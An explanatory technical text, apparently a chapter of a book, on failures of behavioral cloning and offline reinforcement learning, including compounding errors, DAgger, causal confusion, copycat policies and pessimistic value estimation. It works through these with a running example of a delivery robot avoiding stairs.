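A clone that errs on 0.1% of steps has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of going off course at least once in a 1,000-step episode. On average, it makes one error per episode if it always recovers immediately, but spends about 368 steps off course if it never recovers. The quadratic growth is easier to see in shorter episodes. A clone that never recovers is off course for an average of 4.9 steps in a 100-step episode and 18.8 in a 200-step episode, nearly four times as many.

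Careful demonstrators make this worse, because they rarely get into trouble and so rarely show how to get out of it. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart around a track floating in space by copying a person's driving. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because most laps were alike and few contained a recovery. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the planner had never been in. The office robot's data has the same gap. The better its operator is at keeping it a metre from the stairs, the fewer examples there are of it backing away from ten centimetres.

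Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), collects the missing data. The program first trains a policy on the demonstrations and lets it act. An expert then supplies the right action for each state the policy reached. The program adds these pairs to the dataset and trains a new policy on all the data. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost under DAgger is about uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover in a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the episode length T. But an operator can't steer a robot back up once it has gone over the top stair, so u can be as large as T. The bound is then quadratic again, and DAgger's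 guarantee adds nothing for irreversible mistakes like this one.

Collecting the data is also risky, because the learner has to go near the danger for the expert to label what it finds there. The game put the kart back on the track after every fall. A real robot would need someone ready to take the controls, or a simulator to practise in.

### Two revisions of the quadratic bound

Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth is often avoidable without an expert's corrections. They assume that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, that one policy covers all time steps, and that the policies under consideration include the demonstrator's own. Cloning with the −log π loss then loses at most about

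R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrated runs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and R is the range of possible total reward. The length of the run appears only through R. If each step can earn up to 1 point, R equals the length and the loss grows linearly.

The analysis considers whole runs instead of single steps. A candidate policy that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of matching 100 full demonstrated runs, and about a 0.004% chance of matching 1,000. Enough demonstrations therefore eliminate nearly all such policies, however long the runs are. The worked case arrived at 63% by holding the error rate at 0.1% per step. Foster and colleagues' result implies that, with enough data, this rate should fall as runs get longer. As predicted, they found that clones did no worse on longer runs in a simulated walking robot and an Atari game.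 When the demonstrator's choices are partly random, quadratic growth can return.

If a fall loses 1,000 points and a delivery earns 10, the possibility of a fall makes R about a hundred times larger, so guaranteeing the same bound on lost points takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. By the same elimination argument, we need about 168,000 demonstrated runs to be 95% confident that a robot policy chosen from a million candidates deviates in fewer than 1 run in 10,000. Nobody has to fall during those runs, but rare harm still requires a lot of data. Most deviations would be harmless, so the true rate of falls could be far lower, but we can't tell from the demonstrations how much lower.

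The second revision is less encouraging. Counting mismatches makes sense for a choice between left and right, but a steering angle never matches exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study stable systems with continuous actions. In a stable system, a disturbance dies away quickly by itself. They prove that in some of these systems, the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the run, relative to its error on the demonstrations. To illustrate exponential growth, an error of one millimetre that increases by 5% per step would reach 13 centimetres after 100 steps and a metre after about 142.

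In their proof, an imitator can't tell from the demonstrations which of two possible worlds it is in. Each world has its own expert, whose policy keeps that world stable but would destabilise the other. An imitator that did nothing would be safe in both worlds but would match the demonstrations badly. To match them, it has to act in a way that is wrong for one of the worlds, and there its small errors grow. The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's runs, including offline reinforcement learning. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and acting at random both led to larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up, and by the end both did better than all the learned policies.

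The researchers constructed these worst cases and also describe ways around them. In their simulations, methods that robotics engineers already use, such as executing four or eight planned actions before looking again, reduced the growth. But if a person steps out in the middle of the sequence, the robot won't notice until it next looks. Plain cloning also works well when the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are "spread", covering a broad region around the expert's usual path. A very careful demonstrator instead supplies nearly identical runs. If disturbances can grow by themselves, as when a robot balances on two wheels, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

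### The brake light and the pedestrian

The clone can misjudge situations it has seen as well as new ones. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive from camera footage of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is on in nearly every frame in which the driver is braking, so the network can predict braking from the light, which is much easier than recognising pedestrians.

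On the road, the dashboard light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so it drives into the pedestrian without braking. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered can't use the light, so it learns to brake in response to the pedestrian and drives well.

In ordinary prediction, an irrelevant cue does little harm as long as it keeps accompanying the right answer. The brake light stops doing so once the imitator takes over, because the driver's own braking produced the connection. In de Haan and colleagues' terms, the previous state and action influence both the current camera image and the driver's current action, so the two can be correlated without one causing the other. Cloning learns p(a | x), the probability of an action given the camera image, but a reliable imitator needs p(a | do(x)), the probability of the action if somebody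 set x by hand. Switching the light on by hand would show that it doesn't cause braking, because the driver would carry on.

Extra information therefore improves a network's predictions on the recordings but can make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. In one condition, the network also saw the expert's previous action, which appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen in the Atari games. In the other, it saw the ordinary screen, or random noise in place of the previous action. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held out from training. The networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's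 actions better but scored lower.

De Haan and colleagues also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues, who gave one network the car's recent path and withheld it from another. The network with the history predicted held-out driving better, but it covered only about half the distance (145, compared with 269 for the other network) and averaged more collisions (6.5, compared with 3.4). Collision counts varied widely, so the difference in distance is more reliable.

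Their remedy searches for the features that cause the expert's actions. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or about a billion for 30 features. Training a network for each set is impractical, so they train one network, hiding a random set of features from it at each step and telling it which are hidden. The trained network acts as a different policy for each set. They then score a few of these policies, fit a simple model of how much each feature helps or hurts, and use it to choose the best set. The scores can come from the total reward of a run or from an expert's answers about the states on which the policies disagree most.

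On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes and come close to the performance of networks trained without the misleading cue. Asking the expert also helped there and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands on Hopper. For the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 features. The reward-based method removed the effect of the misleading cue in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but expert answers did not help. De Haan and colleagues think expert answers failed because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward, a weakness the cloning objective shares.

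In all of these tests, the researchers had added the confusing cue on purpose, and the method works less well if a feature mixes causes with irrelevant cues. The method also has to test candidate policies by letting them act. A policy that relies on the wrong cue loses points in a game, but in a real car it may hit the pedestrian before the search rules it out.

### Repeating the last action

The most common misleading cue may be the agent's own recent behaviour. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action predicts every frame correctly except the one in which the light changes. If this policy drove the car, it would never set off. They call this the copycat problem and expect it wherever the expert's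 actions change slowly and the learner can work out the previous action from what it sees.

A copycat is particularly dangerous when the right action is to stop. If a driver switches between accelerating and braking once in every 1,000 frames, the copycat has an error rate of 0.1%, as in the worked case above. But all of its errors fall on the switches, including every moment when the driver noticed a hazard and began to brake. A policy with the same number of errors scattered over empty road would have the same average error rate.

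Wen and colleagues tested cloned policies for copycat behavior on six simulated robots by measuring how well a policy's last nine actions predicted its next one. The clones were more predictable than the expert in every task. The error in predicting the clone's actions was about an eighth of the error for the expert on Hopper and about a fortieth on a simulated humanoid. Some clones trained to imitate a running robot never started to move.

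To prevent this, they trained a second network to recover the previous action from the clone's internal features, and trained the clone to make that impossible. The second network also receives the current action, so the clone can keep whatever the two actions have in common and loses only the remaining information about the previous one. A further penalty discourages the clone from passing on unnecessary detail. Average scores rose from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper, where the expert scored 1,780, and from 592 to 1,296 on a walking robot, where the expert scored 2,428. On the humanoid they rose only from 565 to 671, while the expert scored 4,963. The improvement was not significant when the robots learned from images.

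*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a simpler remedy for self-driving cars, which is to hide the car's past positions in half of the training examples. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their six robots, it scored below ordinary cloning on five.

The problem persists in recent systems. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that one cloned policy for fast drone flight had a median error of 0.02 metres per second on 5,000 held-out frames of expert flight and chose the same manoeuvre as the expert in 98% of them. But it completed none of its 60 missions, crashing in 52% and running out of time in the rest. Two variants crashed in 70% and 83% of their missions. The expert's consecutive commands usually differed by no more than about 0.02 metres per second, so a policy could match the recordings almost exactly by repeating the expert's last command.

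The clone's median error was 0.50 metres per second in states that a drone reached under a learned policy, and more than a fifth of its commands there pointed over 45 degrees away from the expert's. After retraining with DAgger, the policy still used the shortcut on expert frames. It did use the camera image in states from its own flights, but its error there was still 0.49 metres per second.

### When the misleading cue stands for danger

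Suppose yellow tape marks the stairs on the third floor, and the operator swings wide there every time. The clone may learn to avoid the tape rather than the stairs. It will then swing wide of tape in a harmless corridor, which wastes a second or two, and pass too close to an unmarked staircase on the fourth floor. Observers on the third floor won't notice the mistake, because the robot still swings wide of the stairs there.

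The rarer a danger is in the demonstrations, the harder it is to separate from its surroundings. If the operator worked near only one staircase, the tape, the poster on the wall and the view of the lift are present when she is cautious as reliably as the drop is. Recordings from twenty staircases would break most of these correlations, but a real hazard may appear in only one place or on one day. Unused recordings from the same building don't help, because they contain the same correlations. Monkeys learn from a frightened companion to fear some kinds of cue more readily than others, but a network has no such tendency unless its earlier training supplied one.

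Causal confusion can also make the clone react too late. Brake lights, slower speeds and a robot already leaning into a turn are all effects of the demonstrator's caution, so a clone that relies on them can continue a careful manoeuvre but can't start one, and starting it is usually what prevents the harm.

Several remedies have the demonstrator indicate what mattered to them. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. During training, it penalised the network when its internal activity concentrated on parts of the image the person had not looked at. In the Atari games with the previous action on screen, average scores were 27.1% above ordinary cloning, while the next best method of the same type gained 12.8%. In two of the games, the gain was close to zero. The driving score improved by about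 8% on familiar and unfamiliar routes.

Gaze could be especially useful for learning about danger, because people look at a hazard even when they don't have to act on it. But the method assumes that demonstrators look at the causes of their actions, and an operator who knows a staircase by heart may not look at it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method does not address the copycat problem, which arises over time rather than from one part of the image.

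People can state the cause more directly. In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues had demonstrators attach small markers to the objects that mattered and describe what they were doing aloud. The program blanks out everything the person didn't mention, learns the task from what remains, and then trains another network to extract the same features from ordinary images, so the robot needs no markers afterwards. Ten people taught a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. With seven minutes of teaching data, the robot trained this way brought the cup to the machine in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for ordinary cloning, even though cloning had 15 demonstrations and the new method 13.

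In a simulated task, the robot learned to pick up a block from the left and right of a table and then had to find it in the middle. The new method nearly always succeeded, while the alternatives succeeded less than 20% of the time. Some of this advantage probably came from extra images that covered the whole table and were labelled with the block's position. The coffee machine and the block were also present in every demonstration, so these tests don't show how well a person could mark a danger that rarely appears. The demonstrator must also know about a hazard to mark it.

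Other methods try to find the causes automatically. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds the search for causes into the robot's policy and reports better results than the original policy. The method can't check every set of causes because there are 153,600 image features. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the starting state of each demonstration and hide any feature that shows no statistical link, through that state, to the expert's later actions. Their method needs no rewards or further questions to the expert, and they prove that under certain conditions it never hides a true cause.

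One of those conditions is that the statistical test detects every real link. A warning sign that appeared in 2 of 1,000 demonstrations could easily fail the test, because it hardly ever affected what the expert did. The program might then hide the feature that mattered most.

### Inferring the cost of a fall from careful behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning seems better suited to danger than cloning because it estimates what the demonstrator wanted. With a reward function that heavily penalises falling, the robot could plan sensibly on the fourth floor or when a crowd blocks its usual route. But many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

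Suppose the operator always steers around a puddle and around the open staircase, and each detour takes one second, which loses 0.01 points. If the consequences of driving into either are certain, her behaviour shows only that each is worse than losing 0.01 points. Driving into the puddle might lose 0.02 points and falling down the stairs 1,000, or the other way round, and the best route would be the same. The two reward functions favour different routes only when the detours are longer. If the only way around took five minutes, or 3 points, the robot should drive through the puddle and still avoid the stairs, but it can't learn from the demonstrations which of the two to avoid.

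A learner that allows for demonstrators' mistakes can still struggle to tell a minor hazard from a severe one. A common assumption is that the demonstrator avoids a hazard with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d measures how much worse the hazard is than the detour. This probability is 99.3% for d = 5, 99.995% for d = 10 and practically 100% for d = 1,000. If she avoids the hazard 100 times out of 100, d = 5 becomes somewhat less likely, but the odds of d = 1,000 against d = 10 rise by a factor of only 1.005. Raising them by a factor of 20 would take about 66,000 passes without a slip. If she occasionally stepped in the puddle, the learner could tell that it was minor, but a demonstrator who is careful about everything doesn't step in it.

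Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, argue that people become much more careful when a catastrophe is possible. An operator might take the same path around the stairs as around the puddle, but slow to a crawl beside the stairs and keep both hands on the controls. An ordinary analysis of her route discards this difference. Hanslope and Aitchison add her carefulness to the inference as a separate signal, so the inferred reward function has to account for where she was careful as well as where she went.

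A simple calculation shows how this could break the tie. Suppose people are visibly careful near 80% of catastrophic hazards and 10% of minor ones, and the robot initially considers the two kinds equally likely. After it sees one careful pass, the odds are 8 to 1 that the hazard is catastrophic. After three independent careful passes, the odds would be 512 to 1, though passes by the same person on the same day are hardly independent.

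Hanslope and Aitchison report that, with the carefulness signal, inverse reinforcement learning can tell catastrophic outcomes from merely undesirable ones. Recognising carefulness in a person's movements may well be harder. People also slow down because they are tired, because someone is watching or because the parcel is fragile, and an expert who has passed the same drop every day for years may show no special care. A robot could also attribute the carefulness to the yellow tape rather than the drop.

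Even a perfect signal would only sort hazards into two groups, without measuring how bad the hazards in either group are. It would identify a fall as catastrophic, but the robot still couldn't determine whether avoiding a 1 in 10,000 risk of one is worth ten seconds or ten minutes. To be cautious, the robot could plan for the largest penalty consistent with the demonstrations, but they set only a lower limit on the penalty. Without an upper limit from another source, the robot would treat any detour as worthwhile, and if no detour existed it would stay in the loading bay.

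## How offline reinforcement learning treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous

Unlike the operator's steering, the fleet's logs include the results of each action, and a learner can study them without causing more falls. But it has to estimate the value of actions that the robots in the log took only a few times or never. The usual pessimism about such actions makes the learner cautious, but for reasons that have little to do with harm.

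### How value learning fails on a fixed record

Many offline methods estimate a function Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Q-learning, the method behind the DQN in the hillside game, goes through the record and moves each estimate towards

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum covers every action available in the next state s′, including those missing from the record.

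Suppose every robot in the log took the corner by the stairs slowly. The network still estimates the value of taking it at full speed, because it estimates a value for every action, but the log has no outcomes to check that estimate against. The target for the state before the corner is based on the highest estimate at the corner, so an overestimate for full speed gets selected and makes that target too high, while an underestimate has no effect. Further passes through the log carry the error back through earlier states to the loading bay. The trained policy then drives the robot to the corner and takes it at full speed.

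The overestimate tends to grow with the number of untried actions. If ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the network's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5. With a hundred untried actions, it averages about 2.5. If every step adds 1.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the total overestimate can reach about 150.

An online learner makes the same mistakes, but it can correct them by acting. It takes the corner at full speed, falls and lowers its estimate of that action's value. An offline learner can't make this correction, and Levine and colleagues observe that methods that reuse old experience during online learning often fail without new experience.

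Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated the failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained DDPG, a standard value-learning method for continuous movements, on fixed data. In one experiment, the data were a million steps by an expert. The offline agent soon chose actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task. In another, one agent practised online while a second of the same type trained on the same data. Only the first agent chose which actions to try, and the second did much worse in every trial. Adding a lot of random variation to the recorded actions didn't solve the problem. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar result on Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced their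 data.

To address this, Fujimoto and colleagues limit the agent to actions that resemble those in the recorded data. One network proposes such actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. They prove that, when outcomes don't depend on chance, a simple version of this method does at least as well from any recorded state as the policy that produced the data.

When outcomes depend on chance, even recorded actions can mislead the learner. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that tabular Q-learning, trained on a fixed record, learns the correct values for a world in which each action's outcomes occur as often as they do in the record. If a record contains 500 tries of option B from the earlier example and none led to the 1,000-point loss, the loss never occurs in that world, so the learner prefers B to A.

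### A penalty based on counts

The simplest form of pessimism lowers the estimate for each action according to how often the record contains it:

pessimistic value = average recorded target − β/√n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the record contains action a in state s, and the designers choose β. The formula uses a square root because the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. With a large enough β, the true value is unlikely to lie below the pessimistic one. An action with no entries gets the lowest value possible. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a penalty of this type in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021).

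Suppose the robot has three ways past the third-floor stairs, and no trip in the log ended in a fall. The last two columns show the pessimistic values for a small and a large β.

| Action | Trips in the log | Average points | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide detour | 10,000 | 9.65 | 9.64 | 9.60 |
| Slowly past the stairs | 400 | 9.80 | 9.75 | 9.55 |
| Full speed past the stairs | 4 | 9.90 | 9.40 | 7.40 |

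Without a penalty, the robot passes the stairs at full speed. With β = 1 it passes them slowly, and with β = 5 it takes the detour.

Suppose the detour carries no risk of a fall, while the risk is 1 in 10,000 for passing slowly and 1 in 100 at full speed. Four fast trips or 400 slow ones would each have about a 96% chance of containing no fall, so this log is not unusual. After counting the 1,000 points lost in a fall, the detour is worth 9.65 points, passing slowly 9.70 and full speed about −0.2. The small penalty therefore leads to the best choice, passing slowly. The large penalty leads to the detour, which loses 0.05 points per trip by comparison, and having no penalty leads to full speed, which loses nearly 10.

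How well the penalty protects against a rare loss depends on β. Suppose a log contains 10,000 trials of A and some trials of B in which the loss never occurred. With β = 1, the learner switches to B once the log has 83 trials of it, and the chance that 83 trials all miss the loss is 92%. With β = 10, it needs just over 2,500 trials, and the chance falls to about 8%. With β = 1,000, about the size of the loss, it needs more than 9,800, and the chance falls to about 1 in 18,000. But that learner would need just as many trials of B even if B could never cause the loss.

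Someone therefore has to tell the algorithm how large a loss could be, because it can't learn this from a record that doesn't contain the loss. A more refined penalty can make the problem worse. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty with a term that grows with how much the recorded outcomes of an action vary. This makes good use of limited data, but if an action is occasionally fatal and the record contains only survivors, the outcomes look uniform and the term nearly vanishes.

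### Conservative Q-learning

Counting works for a table of states but not for camera images, which hardly ever repeat exactly. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the pessimism into the training objective instead. Their most widely used version trains the network to minimise

α · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) ] − α · E[ Q(s, a_rec) ] + ½ E[ (Q(s, a_rec) − target)² ]

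where E is an average over the record and a_rec is the recorded action.

The last term is ordinary Q-learning, which moves the estimate for each recorded action towards its target. The first term is a soft maximum over all actions, recorded or not. Minimising it lowers the estimates, especially the highest ones, so an inflated estimate for an untried action falls the most. The first term alone would also lower the values of good recorded actions, so the second term raises the estimates for recorded actions. The designers choose α, which sets the weight of these two terms relative to the third.

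If we treat the three averages in the table as fixed targets, we can solve this objective exactly. With α = 0.01, the values settle at 9.66 for the detour, 9.69 for passing slowly and 7.89 for full speed, so the robot passes slowly. With α = 0.1, they settle at 9.68, 9.03 and 5.95, so the robot takes the detour. The detour's value is now slightly above its recorded average. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overestimate common actions. They prove only that the policy's average value is not overestimated, provided that α is large enough. The α required depends on the largest possible reward or loss, so somebody must also know how large that could be for the guarantee to hold.

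If the log were a hundred times longer with the same proportions, the count-based penalties would be a tenth as large. The conservative values depend on each action's share of the record, so they would not change unless the designers lowered α. Robots would have passed slowly on 40,000 trips, but that action would still lose almost 0.8 points with α = 0.1, because they did something else 96% of the time.

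### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

If pessimism keeps an agent close to its recorded data, the data may shape its behaviour more than the rewards do. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by giving agents useless or even reversed rewards.

The simplest test is a 5-by-5 grid with a key and some lava. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the key, loses 1 point for touching lava, and loses 0.01 for any other move. The record contains 500 episodes. In 100, the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it walks into the lava. An episode ends when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the 20 steps are up.

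A clone copies the majority, walks into the lava and scores −1.19. A pessimistic algorithm called PEVI, which uses the count-based penalty, reaches the key and scores 0.92, the best possible total. It also scores 0.92 when the recorded rewards are all zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or reversed in sign, so that touching lava earns a point.

PEVI succeeds because the recorded episodes end when the agent touches lava. With no data on what follows, PEVI assigns the rest of the episode a value lower than any real continuation could have, which outweighs the point for touching lava. Only the runs to the key last all 20 steps, so only they avoid this low value. Li and colleagues call this pattern, in which the longer recorded runs are also the better ones, a length bias. The world is deterministic, so the low value for missing data was enough without the β/√n penalty.

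They then trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms on much harder tasks, including Hopper and a two-legged walker, which both have to move forward without falling. Hopper's true reward gives a point for each step upright, plus more for speed. With the sign reversed, an agent loses points for staying up, and falling is a sure way to stop losing them.

On a medium-quality Hopper record, the recorded runs scored 44 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, and a clone scored 53. ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm, scored 85 with the true rewards, 94 with zero rewards, and 92 with either random or reversed rewards. Its agents stayed up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps with every kind of wrong reward, compared with 457 in the record and 541 for the clone. On the walker's medium record, ATAC scored 87 with the true rewards and 73 to 77 with the wrong ones, still above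 the clone's 68.

Li and colleagues deleted the entries in which the robot fell, then trained agents on the remaining data with wrong rewards. When the data includes falls as normal final states, an agent can fall and still stay within the data. Without those entries, falling leads to states the data doesn't cover. The agents stayed upright to avoid those states, although no reward penalized falling.

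The effect depends on the algorithm. Conservative Q-learning scored 81 on the walker's medium dataset when trained with the true rewards, but only 2 with zero rewards and 15 with reversed ones.

The damage from wrong rewards also depends on the record. Runs of the half-cheetah, a third simulated robot, cannot end early, so they all last 1,000 steps and there is no length bias. On a record that mixes medium and expert runs, ATAC scored 92 with the true rewards and between 41 and 46 with the wrong ones, well below the clone's 68. Wrong rewards did little damage on the half-cheetah's expert record, where staying close to the data meant copying an expert.

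Varied records cause trouble because they contain many ways to survive. One Hopper record contains experience from many stages of an agent's training. Trained on this record with the true rewards, PSPI, a second provably pessimistic algorithm, scored 101. With reversed rewards, it stayed upright for all 1,000 steps in every test but scored only 31, because it had learned to survive without making much progress. Li and colleagues point out that variety, which researchers usually want in offline data, can hurt when the rewards are poor.

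Li and colleagues found another source of length bias in fifteen tasks with a robot arm. They ended each successful run with a signal that the goal had been reached, which the algorithms treat as staying at the goal for ever, while failed runs timed out. When the arm had to insert a peg, ATAC succeeded 92% of the time with reversed rewards and 82% with the true ones, compared with 58% for a clone. In the original version of these tasks, all runs have the same length and this bias is generally absent.

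### Pessimism as a constraint

Li and colleagues explain these results with a theorem. They show that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

maximise the recorded reward, subject to E[ Σ γᵗ · 1{(sₜ, aₜ) is outside the data support} ] = 0

The bracket equals 1 whenever the agent is in a situation, or takes an action, that the data never cover. The constraint therefore requires the agent to stay, for the whole run, within the situations and actions found in the data.

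Their proof covers all reward functions that agree with the recorded rewards inside the data support but may be very low outside it. A pessimistic algorithm has to do nearly as well as possible under every one of these functions, because the recorded data are consistent with all of them. One of the functions subtracts a large penalty for each step outside the support. An agent that often left the support would do badly under that function, so the learned policy must rarely leave. The probability of leaving shrinks as the amount of data and the degree of pessimism increase. They prove this for ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not for conservative Q-learning.

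The constraint applies to whole runs, unlike copying, which works one action at a time. A clone in the lava grid always takes a recorded action, but those actions lead it to a place the record doesn't cover. A pessimistic agent plans ahead to avoid that place.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that staying within the data is good. That requires either correct recorded rewards or what Li and colleagues call a positive bias in the data, meaning that every policy that stays within the data and follows the recorded rewards also does well under the true rewards. They also assume that the data cover the best policy.

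Deleting harmful entries from the data should therefore make an agent safe. If the remaining data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay among them, a pessimistic agent should rarely leave them. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, in which a simulated point robot or car has to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles without incurring safety costs. They removed every entry with a safety cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest without any safety constraint.

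By the published averages, ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 records and PSPI on six. The best specialised safety method for each record, which trained on all the data, did so on seven. But the filtered agents often earned less reward, and they failed badly on the circle tasks, where ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit. Li and colleagues trained only three agents per setting and call these results preliminary. They also chose each algorithm's degree of pessimism by running the trained agents in a simulator, and doing this on a real road would be dangerous.

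The filter uses cost labels to decide which entries to delete. It deletes an entry with a tiny cost as well as one that records a disaster, and the agent never learns how large the costs were.

### A penalty for ignorance

Pessimism penalises an agent's ignorance about an action, whether or not the action is harmful. In the table, full speed past the stairs gets a value of 7.40 with β = 5 because the log contains only four such trips. Suppose the building opens a new corridor that is just as quick and completely safe, and the log contains four trips through it. Its recorded average is also 9.90, so its pessimistic value is 7.40 too. The robot avoids both routes, and each time it takes the detour instead of the new corridor, it earns about 0.25 points less without reducing any risk.

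Now suppose the wide detour runs through a narrow kitchen, where robots bruise somebody's ankle on one trip in fifty, and the log doesn't record injuries. The log contains 10,000 trips through the kitchen, so the penalty for unfamiliarity is only 0.05 points, and a pessimistic robot will keep using the route even though about 200 of those trips hurt somebody. More data would strengthen the robot's preference for the route, because the penalty would shrink while the injuries remained unrecorded. Mislabeled data has the same effect. If the software logs each collision as a normal stop, the robot will treat it as one.

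The weight an offline agent gives to a harm therefore comes from two sources that may be unrelated. The recorded rewards determine how much it gives up to avoid known harms, and the penalty determines how much it gives up to avoid unfamiliar actions. The two work together when the rewards are accurate and dangerous actions are rare in the record. Records made by careful people often meet both conditions, but this depends on who made the record, and adjusting β or α cannot change it.

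Li and colleagues warn that a record can also be biased against what its users want, and that an offline agent may then behave wrongly even if its rewards are right. Suppose supervisors stop any robot that falls behind schedule, and the log for that trip ends there. Careful robots are slow, so their trips often end early, while reckless robots reach their destinations, and the length bias now favours recklessness. Li and colleagues add that offline agents may pick up social biases from their data, and that changing the reward labels won't easily correct them. The engineers would need to collect different data, or at least let the careful robots finish their trips.

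### When it does better than cloning

Offline reinforcement learning can use a record that mixes good and bad behaviour, whereas a clone needs a good one. In tests by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, a clone scored 109 on expert Hopper data and conservative Q-learning scored 110. When the data combined expert runs with random ones, the clone's score fell to 10 while conservative Q-learning's stayed at 110.

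Offline reinforcement learning and cloning are more closely matched when the data come from an expert. Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that if the data match the best policy exactly and nothing else is known about the task, no offline method can guarantee a smaller loss than cloning, apart from minor factors. Neither method has data on which action is best in states the expert never visited.

They find that offline reinforcement learning can do better than behavioral cloning even with near-expert data if the task has few "critical states", where only a few of the available actions are almost as good as the best one. In other states, many actions are. For example, a robot crossing a lobby can take almost any path towards the far door, but it has to be precise at the door itself. The learner can tell from rewards that many paths across the lobby work, so it can settle on a good one quickly,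 whereas a clone tries to reproduce whichever paths the expert took.

In their analysis, the two methods do equally well in the critical states, and offline learning does better only in the others. Their example of a task without this structure is a walk along a cliff, where one wrong action at any point means a fall. Offline learning would also have no advantage for a robot that spends its whole day on the edge of a staircase, because the robot would always be in a critical state.

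Starting somewhere new can also favour offline learning, and so can noisy data. If a noisy record covers the states that the best policy visits often, the upper bound on offline learning's loss grows with the square root of the task's length, while the bound for cloning an expert grows linearly. In three simulated grasping tasks, clones of an expert succeeded between 15% and 33% of the time. Conservative Q-learning succeeded between 86% and 92% of the time with an equal amount of data from a noisy expert, including failed attempts. It could learn from the failures what to avoid and how to get back on course. As with DAgger, though, collecting such data near a real staircase may be too dangerous.

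These results depended on careful tuning. With expert data and standard settings, conservative Q-learning did worse than cloning on two of the three grasping tasks. After it was tuned using only the recorded data, it did better on all three. Cloning still did better on some other tasks, such as opening a door with a robotic hand, where it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 79% for conservative Q-learning. In Li and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, cloned policies also often did better than offline methods that had the true rewards. For example, a cloned policy picked an object from a bin 72% of the time, compared with 41% for the offline method ATAC.

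### Excessive caution and the move to online training

The penalty from 2020 is still in use. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025), for example, adds it when training teams of agents so that they don't overrate actions missing from their data. Researchers are also trying to make such methods less cautious where caution has no benefit.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the target. Ordinary Q-learning takes one recorded reward and then relies on an estimate for everything that follows. Peng's Q(λ), an older method that they adapt, follows the recorded run for longer:

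Gₜ = rₜ + γ [ (1 − λ) max Q(sₜ₊₁, a) + λ Gₜ₊₁ ]

This is the ordinary target when λ = 0. As λ approaches 1, the target consists mostly of rewards that a robot actually received, and the network's estimates for untried actions matter less. The learned values are then closer to those of the policy that produced the record, which by itself keeps the agent near the data. Kim and Oh report that this reduces excessive pessimism and outperforms methods with one-step targets on standard tests. They also prove that the learned policy does at least as well as the policy that produced the record.

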